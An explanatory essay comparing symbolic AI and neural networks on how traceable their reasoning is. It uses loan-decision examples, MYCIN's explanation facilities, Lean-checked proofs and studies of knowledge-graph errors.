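# Symbolic AI and neural networks: traceable reasoning against representational power

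## Two ways for a machine to hold knowledge

Symbolic AI and neural networks are the two main approaches to artificial intelligence. A symbolic system reasons by applying explicit rules to named facts, such as "this patient has a fever". A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers. Researchers have worked on both since the 1950s and have argued for decades over which makes the better foundation. The argument is partly about performance and partly about whether a person can check how a machine reached its conclusion, which is important when the conclusion is a diagnosis or a refused loan.

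### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A symbolic system stores facts and rules of the form "if these things are true, then so is that". A separate inference engine does the reasoning. In the simplest design, it finds a rule whose conditions match the stored facts, adds the rule's conclusion as a new fact, and repeats until no rule adds anything new.

Many systems store each fact in three parts: subject, relation, and object, as in "aspirin, treats, headache". A store of such facts is called a knowledge graph because one can draw each subject and object as a point and each relation as a line between two points. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph launched in 2012, holds more than 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. It records that the novelist Douglas Adams is a human as Q42 P31 Q5. Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid data service of the foundation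 behind Wikipedia, explains that P31 means "instance of" and that the codes let one fact carry labels in hundreds of languages. Wikidata statements also come with references that give their provenance, meaning where each fact came from.

An ontology is the list of categories and relations that a knowledge graph or rule base can use. The survey *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) treats it as the graph's schema. If a bank's ontology has no category for seasonal income, the bank's system cannot hold any fact or rule about it. Another survey, *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), collects definitions of "knowledge graph" that range from any graph of entities and relations to a system that must include both an ontology and a reasoner. The narrower sense, a store of facts separate from the inference engine, is more convenient for comparing the two approaches.

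A small invented example shows the parts at work. A bank has three facts about an applicant:

- Fact 1: applicant, yearly income, 40,000
- Fact 2: applicant, total debt, 18,000
- Fact 3: applicant, payments missed in the past year, 2

It also has two rules:

- Rule 1: If total debt is more than 40% of yearly income, then the applicant is heavily indebted.
- Rule 2: If the applicant is heavily indebted and missed two or more payments in the past year, then refuse the loan.

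The derivation takes two steps. A debt of 18,000 is 45% of 40,000, so facts 1 and 2 satisfy rule 1, and the engine adds a fourth fact, "applicant, debt status, heavily indebted". Facts 3 and 4 satisfy rule 2, so the engine concludes that the bank should refuse. The trace is the record of these facts and steps.

A loan officer can see from the trace that the refusal rests only on income, debt and missed payments, so the applicant's postcode played no part. The rules would not have led to a refusal if the debt had been 16,000, or if there had been one missed payment instead of two. The applicant can also contest a particular step, for instance by showing that one of the missed payments was the bank's error. But the trace doesn't explain why the threshold is 40%. Somebody chose that figure, and the rules treat an applicant at 41% as just as heavily indebted as one at 90%. These two rules also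 can't approve anyone, so the bank needs another rule for that.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple, connected computing elements called units. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the standard description. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight. One unit influences another by its activation multiplied by the connection's weight, so a positive weight raises the second unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it. Input units receive the data and output units give the answer. There may be hidden units between them, which represent neither the data nor the answer.

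The same loan can go through a very small neural network. Its inputs are income (4) and debt (1.8), both in tens of thousands, and the number of missed payments (2). It has two hidden units, A and B, which add up their weighted inputs and replace any negative sum with zero. The weights are made up for this example.

- A = (−0.5 × 4) + (1.2 × 1.8) + (0.3 × 2) + 0.4 = 1.16
- B = (0.3 × 4) − (0.4 × 1.8) + (0.7 × 2) − 0.5 = 1.38
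- Output sum = (1.1 × 1.16) + (0.6 × 1.38) − 1.2 = 0.90

The last number before each equals sign is a constant, which training sets along with the weights. A final function, 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the output sum, converts s to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.71. The bank treats this number as a risk score and refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

Both programs refuse this applicant, but they part company when the facts change slightly:

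| Applicant | Two rules | Network |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Refuse | 0.71, refuse |
| Debt of 16,000 | No refusal | 0.67, refuse |
| One missed payment | No refusal | 0.54, refuse |
| No missed payments | No refusal | 0.36, approve |

The rules change their answer abruptly at 40%, while the network's output changes gradually. Anyone with a calculator can find where that output crosses 0.5, because all eleven of the network's adjustable numbers can be inspected. But the network's units don't come with names. Unit A rises with debt and missed payments and falls with income, so a banker might call it financial strain. Unit B rises with income and missed payments and falls with debt, a combination banking has no word for. The network contains neither a "heavily indebted" category nor a 40% threshold.

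A computer could log every multiplication in a network, and the log would be as complete a trace as the bank's two steps. But its entries, as Smolensky points out for any conventional program that simulates a network, would stand for activations and weights rather than for the concepts people use to describe the task. A large network's log would also run to billions of lines, far too many for a person to read.

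Training sets the weights. Suppose the bank's old files include an applicant with these same figures who repaid in full, so the right score was 0. The network's score was 0.71 too high. For each connection into the output unit, a common procedure multiplies that error by the hidden unit's activation and by a small step size, say 0.1, then subtracts the result from the weight. The weight from A falls from 1.1 to about 1.02, and the weight from B falls from 0.6 to about 0.50. Those two changes alone lower the score to 0.66. A method called backpropagation works out the corresponding changes for the earlier weights. The process repeats for thousands of files, and the network goes through the whole set many times. Nobody writes a rule about debt or assigns unit B its job.

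In larger networks, a concept usually has no unit of its own. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts a local representation, which has one unit for each entity, with a distributed representation, which stores each entity as a pattern over many units and uses each unit in many patterns. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights through which the chimpanzee pattern has its effects. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions automatically rises too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the estimate for gorillas falls again. A program with a separate symbol for each ape needs an additional rule or procedure to get the same effect. But each weight in the network helps to store many patterns, so, as Hinton and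 colleagues state, one cannot point to the place that holds a particular memory, such as the fact about chimpanzees.

Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, apply these ideas. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains that they are trained to predict the token that follows a stretch of text, where a token is a word, part of a word or symbol. Modern networks can have trillions of weights, and language models routinely train on trillions of tokens. Most are built on a design called the transformer, which uses information at one position in the text to direct attention to another, so it can link a pronoun to a noun many sentences earlier.

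The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why this is useful in a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Two bare symbols can only be the same or different, whereas vectors can also be close together or far apart, and so can represent similarities between things. A symbolic system also fits its input to categories fixed in advance, as *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) puts it, while a network fits it to patterns learned in training.

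### Two hypotheses about intelligence

Symbolic AI aimed well beyond loan rules. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis states that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show general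 intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim, like the cell doctrine in biology, and accepted that it might be false. They also assumed that researchers could open up a program and see from a few runs why it had failed.

The alternative, connectionism, started from what early programs did badly. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton observed in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that people were no quicker or more precise than machines, yet were far better at perceiving objects in natural scenes and understanding language. Smolensky turned the approach into a definite hypothesis. He proposed that symbolic rules adequately describe a novice who consciously follows instructions, but that the intuition of a fluent speaker or an experienced physicist is the activity of a network whose units stand for features finer than any everyday concept. On this view, no description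 of that intuition in everyday concepts can be at once complete, formal and precise, though it can be partly or approximately right. The hypothesis concerns the level at which an exact account exists, and is compatible with conventional computers and networks being able to simulate each other.

Symbolic AI dominated research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Work in this period included hand-written expert systems for medicine and industry, and Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as rules. Several kinds of statistical methods then gained ground. Researchers turned to neural networks in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat the existing technology by a wide margin in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. In 2026 the strongest AI systems are based on neural networks, and they excel even in mathematics and computer code, which researchers had long regarded as suited to symbolic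 methods. Symbolic methods are still used in proof-checking software and computer algebra, and often in combination with neural networks. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

### The claimed trade-off

A common view is that AI gained power by giving up traceability. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, presents the history this way. According to the review, early rule-based systems let users follow the chain of inferences but were brittle and hard to scale, while deep neural networks are accurate but very hard to understand. The review adds that some researchers consider the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

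The trade-off contains two claims. The first is that a person can trace any conclusion a symbolic system reaches back to the facts and rules that produced it. The second is that rich domains such as language and vision may have no readable representation, meaning one whose parts a trained person can name, follow and use to predict behaviour.

Neither claim implies the other. A rule base could grow so large that nobody can follow its traces, but that would not settle whether vision has a readable representation. Conversely, somebody might find a readable representation of language, perhaps inside a trained network. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this possibility in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the internal vectors of several language models with close approximations built from explicit symbolic structure, and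 the models' behaviour remained largely unchanged. Such a discovery would leave the bank's two rules just as traceable, but it would mean that traceability requires giving up less power than connectionists have supposed. A designer in a rich domain has to choose between power and a trace only if both claims hold, so the following sections test them separately.

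## What it means to trace a machine's reasoning

The claim that a person can trace any conclusion a symbolic system reaches is harder to test than it looks, because people use "traceable" for at least five different properties. The bank's loan refusal illustrates all of them:

- The bank has a complete record if it holds every fact, rule and step that led to the refusal.
- It has provenance if it knows where each fact and rule came from, such as who reported the missed payments and who chose the 40% threshold.
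- Its explanation is faithful if the reasons in the refusal letter are the ones that produced the refusal, as opposed to a plausible story that somebody composed afterwards.
- The reasoning is comprehensible if the loan officer and the applicant can follow it.
- The system is correctable if fixing one wrong fact changes every conclusion that depended on it and leaves the others alone.

A system can have some of these properties without the rest. A log of a large neural network's multiplications is complete and faithful but not comprehensible. If the bank writes "insufficient income" in its letter, the applicant will understand the reason, but it may not be the real one.

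*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of comprehensibility. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for example whether one can prove that training will converge to a single solution.

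The small loan network from the previous section is simulatable but not decomposable, because its unit B has no everyday meaning. A rule base with 100,000 plainly worded rules is decomposable but not simulatable. Simple linear models are algorithmically transparent, unlike deep networks. Hand-written rules involve no training, so the nearest equivalent for them is knowing how their authors arrived at them.

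Simulatability also depends on whether one wants to follow a single decision or the whole model. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, can have a million endpoints and still reach any of them in about 20 tests. A person could easily check one decision without knowing what the tree does in general. For this reason, Lipton denies that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The argument is based on the limits of human attention, not on experiments, but it is hard to dispute for very large rule bases.

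Lipton contrasts this with post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model without revealing how the model works. People's explanations of their own decisions may also be post-hoc. A doctor, for example, might reach a diagnosis by one process and explain it by another.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its designers expected doctors to accept its advice more readily if it could explain its actions. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how they enabled it to do so.

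Rule 009 is typical of MYCIN's knowledge: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When the conditions were less than certain, MYCIN multiplied the factor by the certainty of the weakest one, so a weakest condition at 0.8 gave this rule's conclusion a certainty of 0.64.

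The bank's engine worked forwards from facts to conclusions, whereas MYCIN used backward chaining, which starts from the question to be settled. If the goal was to identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could conclude something about its identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, with rules of their own, and for some goals MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer. As it went, it built a history tree that recorded each goal, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed.

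In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN went one level up the tree and printed the rule it was working on, Rule 037. MYCIN had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN went up another level and replied that the family would help to determine the organism's identity, through Rule 003.

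The HOW command traced a condition down the tree to the rule or answer behind it. When the doctor typed HOW for the condition about oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027, which had assigned 0.8 to the possibility that the organism could live with or without oxygen and 0.2 to the possibility that it could not tolerate oxygen. For the Gram stain, MYCIN displayed "You said so" and the number of the question. It could also explain why it had not reached a different conclusion by finding the rules that would have led there and reporting what had blocked them.

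MYCIN's explanations were faithful by construction because the program built them from the rules and the history tree that had guided the consultation, using fixed templates to turn each rule into English. They gave much less information about provenance, tracing a conclusion back only as far as a rule number or the doctor's own answer.

### The reasons missing from the rules

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, but MYCIN's explanations were of little use to them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Neither fact appeared in MYCIN, so a student who wanted the medical reason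 for the rule could get only the rule itself.

The rule authors may not have consciously followed the steps that their rules left out. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed in, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey concluded that experts skip the intermediate steps because these stay the same from patient to patient. But the steps matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent stained teeth also knows to break it if the infection might kill the child.

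Some of what MYCIN's rules contained could mislead a reader. A rule linking alcoholism to meningitis applied only to patients over 17. The age condition was there to stop MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking, and was not evidence for the diagnosis. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so a student who wondered why it asked about alcoholism before steroids would have looked for a medical reason that didn't exist. The certainty factors generally combined the probability of a diagnosis with the costs and benefits of considering it in treatment, so a reader of the trace could not tell how much of a 0.4 was probability.

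Clancey's team worked on both the missing reasons and the hidden strategy. One program restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation of why alcoholism mattered was that alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the throat to the lungs, and that they have weaker defences against infection. A larger redesign, NEOMYCIN, separated medical knowledge from diagnostic strategy. It had general rules such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them," and an explicit hierarchy of diseases, so that a student could see the plan behind the questions. Converting the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

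No such repair can be complete, because a causal explanation can always go deeper. The explanation for tetracycline, for example, soon reaches chemical bonding. Clancey suggested stopping where the explanation connects with something the reader already knows, so the right depth varies by reader. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called such an explanation a "post-hoc design rationale" that helps people interpret the rule later and improve it, and gave up the idea that it shows the rule to be correct.

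### The case for reasoning that people can audit

Lenat and Marcus (2023) make the strongest recent case for the symbolic side in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Doug Lenat led the common-sense project Cyc, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models. They list 16 capabilities that a general AI needs before people should trust it where errors have serious consequences.

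The first requirement is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more and more basic answers, ending in first principles or accepted facts, with a known source for every fact and rule. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but they point out that it is expected in science and in important decisions about health and money. Another requirement is defeasibility, the ability to revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives. In critical applications, the system might also have to notify people that it has withdrawn an answer. A third is meta-knowledge, which means the system should be able to reason about the history and sources of its knowledge and explain why its answer has changed since yesterday.

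They argue that language models learn to produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. When a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, it cited a nonexistent article in a real journal, under the names of people who had published there. The physician discovered this only by searching for the article. When an answer is derived from explicit statements, a sceptical reader can examine each statement and find the one to dispute.

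Their worked example starts from a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The system has six common-sense rules:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
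- When something makes you happy, you smile.

To prove that the person is smiling, the engine first assumes that the person is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. The first two rules imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, the engine derives a contradiction. Since it takes the rules and the situation as given, it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. The chain of steps shows why the engine reached that conclusion.

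Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument and not a proof, because each rule holds only by default. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of such rules can go wrong. If six rules each held in 95% of cases and failed independently, all six would hold in about 74% of cases. For a hundred rules that each held in 99% of cases, the figure would be about 37%. Even a perfect trace would list all hundred rules without showing which had failed in a particular case.

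Cyc's logic can express almost anything that people say to each other, but general theorem proving in such a logic is also extremely slow. Cyc's developers switched off their general prover after more than a million queries in a row had timed out. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that applies the quadratic formula and another that calls a procedure for balancing chemical equations. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc still produces a complete trace, with the provenance of every fact and rule. But to check a step carried out by one of these reasoners, an auditor must either trust the reasoner or examine its code.

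### Seventeen million lines of checked proof

Unlike default rules, the valid steps of a mathematical proof hold without exception, so proof should show symbolic reasoning at its most trustworthy. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude, the company's language model.

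Lean is a language for formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs used to take enormous human effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to about 500,000 lines and took 20 work-years. In 2026, AI systems began to write much longer formal proofs, including a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days.

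A formal proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version of the theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Buzzard also reports that of 290 results OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

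The Riemann proof passed this test. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so experts had vetted the definition before the proof existed. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the day after Alpöge's release, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately ran a checker over the 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on and found that they use no axioms beyond Lean's three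 standard ones.

The record is therefore complete and every step is valid, but no person could read it through. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading it once would take about eight years. Ordinary prose would not have helped, since Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that day's AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they were and put this one last.

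On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 13 days at the same pace. They also made an edition for readers that is about four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is not always easier to follow. Rubinstein had begun a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of several AI systems. Its 22 November draft filled 265 pages and still reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements it didn't prove.

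A readable account of a machine's reasoning may be unfaithful here too. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined another AI result, OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so someone who studies the written version is not studying the argument that Lean checked.

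Ten weeks before the Riemann announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to treating solved problems as the aim of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted, they accept that AI can solve major open problems but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warn that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could damage this process. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that human mathematics already included work too long for any one mathematician to fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands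 of pages. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects groups of mathematicians to work out what AI proofs mean, as they have done with human ones.

Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood why it is true, because the statement is short enough for experts to vet and the proof would rest on three axioms they already accept. With loans and diagnoses, somebody has to understand the rules well enough to judge them. A checker could confirm that a loan refusal follows from the bank's two rules, but not that 40% is a sensible threshold.

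### Which properties come with the design

In a symbolic system, one can find a wrong fact and change it, but conclusions already drawn from that fact may remain. Suppose the bank learns that the applicant owed 16,000, not 18,000. A clerk corrects the debt, but the engine has already stored "heavily indebted" as a separate fact. That fact will remain unless the engine starts again from the beginning, or has recorded what each conclusion depends on and can withdraw those that are no longer supported.

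Storing answers in advance makes a system faster but can make it harder to correct. Cyc can infer in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way because, as Lenat and Marcus explain, one of its reasoners stores such indirect locations in advance. A correction to one location must then reach every stored answer that relied on it. Assumptions are also harder to revise when they have no entry of their own. MYCIN's assumption that minors are not alcoholics was part of a rule's conditions, so anyone who wanted to revise it had to search the rules. Lean is stricter because it rechecks whatever depends on a changed definition when someone recompiles, and rejects any proof that no longer works. A person or an AI system still has to repair that proof.

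Symbolic systems can therefore guarantee two of the five properties: a complete record and, if the explanation comes directly from that record, faithfulness. They make provenance and correction possible, but people have to write down the sources and build an engine that tracks dependencies. They don't guarantee comprehensibility, which depends on the length of the reasoning and what the reader knows.

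A neural network's log has the same two properties, so the advantage of a symbolic trace is that its entries are statements about debts or bacteria, which a person can check and dispute one at a time. This is an advantage only if the names in those statements mean what they appear to mean.

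## Whether a named symbol means what its name says

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned other AI researchers that they were misled by the names in their programs, which he called "wishful mnemonics". His example, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, is a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott called this "merely begging the question", because the researcher still has to show that the loop understands anything. He advised the researcher to rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince people that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. In a summary of McDermott's paper, Jocelyn Ireson-Paine notes that he spent three pages on the misuse of "is a", the link that symbolic systems use to place a thing in a category.

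Mitchell finds the same habit among people who work on neural networks. They call training "learning" and give tests names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", though the tests cover only a narrow part of the abilities they are named after.

The bank's two rules look like this after McDermott's treatment:

- Rule 1: If G12 is more than 40% of G11, then the applicant is G20.
- Rule 2: If the applicant is G20 and G13 is two or more, then G30.

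The engine derives G30 in the same two steps as before. A loan officer who saw only this trace could confirm that each step follows from the rules, but would not know what the bank had decided.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

The usual name for this difficulty comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the psychologist Stevan Harnad. The paper defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but that interpretation is "parasitic" on meanings in their own heads, as it is with the words in a book.

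Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters the learner can't read. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as code-breakers have done with ancient scripts, because they can draw on that language and their experience of the world. Someone with no first language would never get started, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position.

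Harnad argued that the common answer, connecting symbols to the world through a camera, for instance, leaves most of the problem unsolved, because the system still has to tell a horse from a mule or a donkey. He proposed grounding elementary symbols in detectors, most of them learned, that pick out distinguishing features, such as those that separate horses from anything they might be confused with. Other symbols could then get their meaning from descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". He considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors, so he saw symbolic AI and neural networks as complementary.

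Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself. An auditor only needs each symbol to correspond reliably to the thing it appears to name. In the bank's system, Rule 1 defines G20 in terms of G11 and G12, so anyone who knows what those two mean can work out that G20 has to do with heavy debt. G11 and G12 get their meaning from outside the system, when a clerk copies figures from a payslip and a credit report. If the clerk enters monthly income where the rules expect yearly income, the engine will put the applicant's debt at 540% of income, even though the trace is complete and faithful and every step is valid.

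### The sprinkler without its labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar argument to question whether symbolic models are more readable than neural networks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he starts from a well-known kind of causal diagram that seems very easy to read. The season influences how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Either one can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

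Here is an example of what such a model computes, using invented numbers. Suppose that in one season it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler independently runs on 20%, and nothing else wets the pavement. The pavement is then dry on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of days and wet on 44%. If it is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.30/0.44, or about 0.68. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain falls back to 0.30, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

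Wentworth then replaces every name with a random string. If "rain" becomes Q7, the model still gives Q7 a probability of 0.68 and lowers it to 0.30 at the same point. The same code could also describe Wentworth's alternative, in which the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, both affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. The arrows have the same arrangement, so a reader cannot tell from them or from the numbers whether Q7 is rain or a hot bedroom.

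Somebody could recover the meaning of Q7 only by comparing it with the world over many days and seeing what it correlates with. According to Wentworth, interpretability researchers face the same task when they try to establish whether a unit in a trained network responds to trees. Writing "tree" beside a variable doesn't make its meaning easier to check. He suggests it may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because people looking at unlabelled units at least have an accurate picture of how little they know.

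### What survives the relabelling

Several people who replied to the post accepted that much of a symbolic system's readability comes from its labels, but still thought symbolic systems had an advantage. One pointed out that a neural network would be readable too if its designers chose a meaning for each unit and set the weights by hand. On this view, deep learning is hard to read because the model is learned. In a hand-built model, people chose a variable to stand for rain, designed the model so that it would, and could test whether it did.

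This is a good answer for small models. It is weaker for large programs, where variables stop meaning what their names suggest and cause many ordinary bugs. It also fails when a symbolic model is learned from data because, as another commenter observed, nobody has time to write a billion labels. A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses probability models as computer programs, offered the Unity game engine and Pixar's image-rendering software as large symbolic models that remain readable. But both deal with subjects, such as mechanics and optics, whose concepts people had already worked out.

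A trace is also of some use without names, because it still shows which inputs a decision used. In the relabelled bank rules, the decision used only G11, G12 and G13. A reader who knows what those three inputs are can rule out the postcode without a name for G20. The same would be true of a larger rule base with many inputs, whereas in a network like the bank's, every input feeds into every score.

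Another commenter argued that structure limits what a system can compute. A Bayes net, a probability model built on a diagram like the sprinkler's, computes answers with a known inference algorithm, whereas a trained neural network might be performing almost any computation. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running such an algorithm on an enormous Bayes net, that would be a major advance even if nobody could read the Bayes net. People who use Bayes nets directly have this knowledge from the start. The participant who put the argument this way accepted it only partly, arguing that a Bayes net without its inference algorithm is just a circuit of local connections, like a neural network.

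These replies show that Wentworth's title is overstated. Relabelling removes a trace's subject matter but leaves the path from inputs to conclusion. A reader who knows the inputs can learn a good deal from that path.

### Five parameters or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with the main point of the post but objected to its title. Byrnes supposes that a problem takes N unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning and M, a much smaller number, with probabilistic programming. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, deep learning is obviously less interpretable. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, that may still be literally true, but it gives the wrong impression, because basically nobody can interpret either system.

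The comparison shows that a relative advantage isn't enough, since N is a thousand times M in both cases. At one second per parameter, a person could look through 5 in five seconds and 5,000 in under an hour and a half. A trillion would take about 32,000 years and a quadrillion about 32 million.

The comparison doesn't show how small M can be for a given task. Byrnes expected that a probabilistic model with general human-level abilities would need billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data. The probabilistic programming researcher was more hopeful, and thought readability might reduce performance on low-level visual patterns but not on things like how furniture is put together from parts.

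### How well names hold up in knowledge graphs

Knowledge graphs give a practical test, because people are meant to be able to rely on the names of their relations. A statement may be false or out of date even though its terms are clear, or it may use a name for something the name doesn't mean. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which audited 557 questions based on Wikidata, gives an example of each. Wikidata still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, which the technology company had left in 2019. It also credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it instead of to Giacometti. The foundry did make the bronze in one sense, but not the one most readers would expect.

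*Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) measured the misuse of names separately from factual accuracy. DBpedia is a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Two of the researchers read 1,243 statements connected with 50 prominent subjects, such as cities and famous composers, and 208 connected with 50 subjects picked at random. They accepted a statement if it made sense and used its terms as intended, even if it might be factually wrong. They rejected 235 (19%) of the statements connected with prominent subjects and 11 (5%) of those connected with random subjects.

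The failures in DBpedia include a medieval physician whose occupation is "Baghdad" and a band whose hometown is "Europe". An inference engine would not detect these errors, which a human reader would notice at once. The rates are approximate because the researchers had already removed some kinds of statements likely to be bad and had limited how often a relation could appear for each subject. Even the lower rate would matter in a long derivation, where small chances of error add up as they do in a chain of default rules.

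Older releases of DBpedia also put many entities in the wrong categories. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) estimated an error rate of 27% in the 2016 release, even for the broadest categories. It estimated rates below 15% for mayors and governors, but 73% for programming languages.

A name may also be ambiguous, as with "Munich", which is both a city and a film. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a knowledge graph of 38.4 million statements by questioning a language model, and attached a description to each entity to distinguish such cases. An automatic judge checked 1,000 statements against web pages and rated 92.8% of them true and 0.5% false. When the judge was given the same kind of statement without the subject's description, it rated 80% true and 7.7% false, which suggests that the descriptions supplied much of the information needed to check the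 statements.

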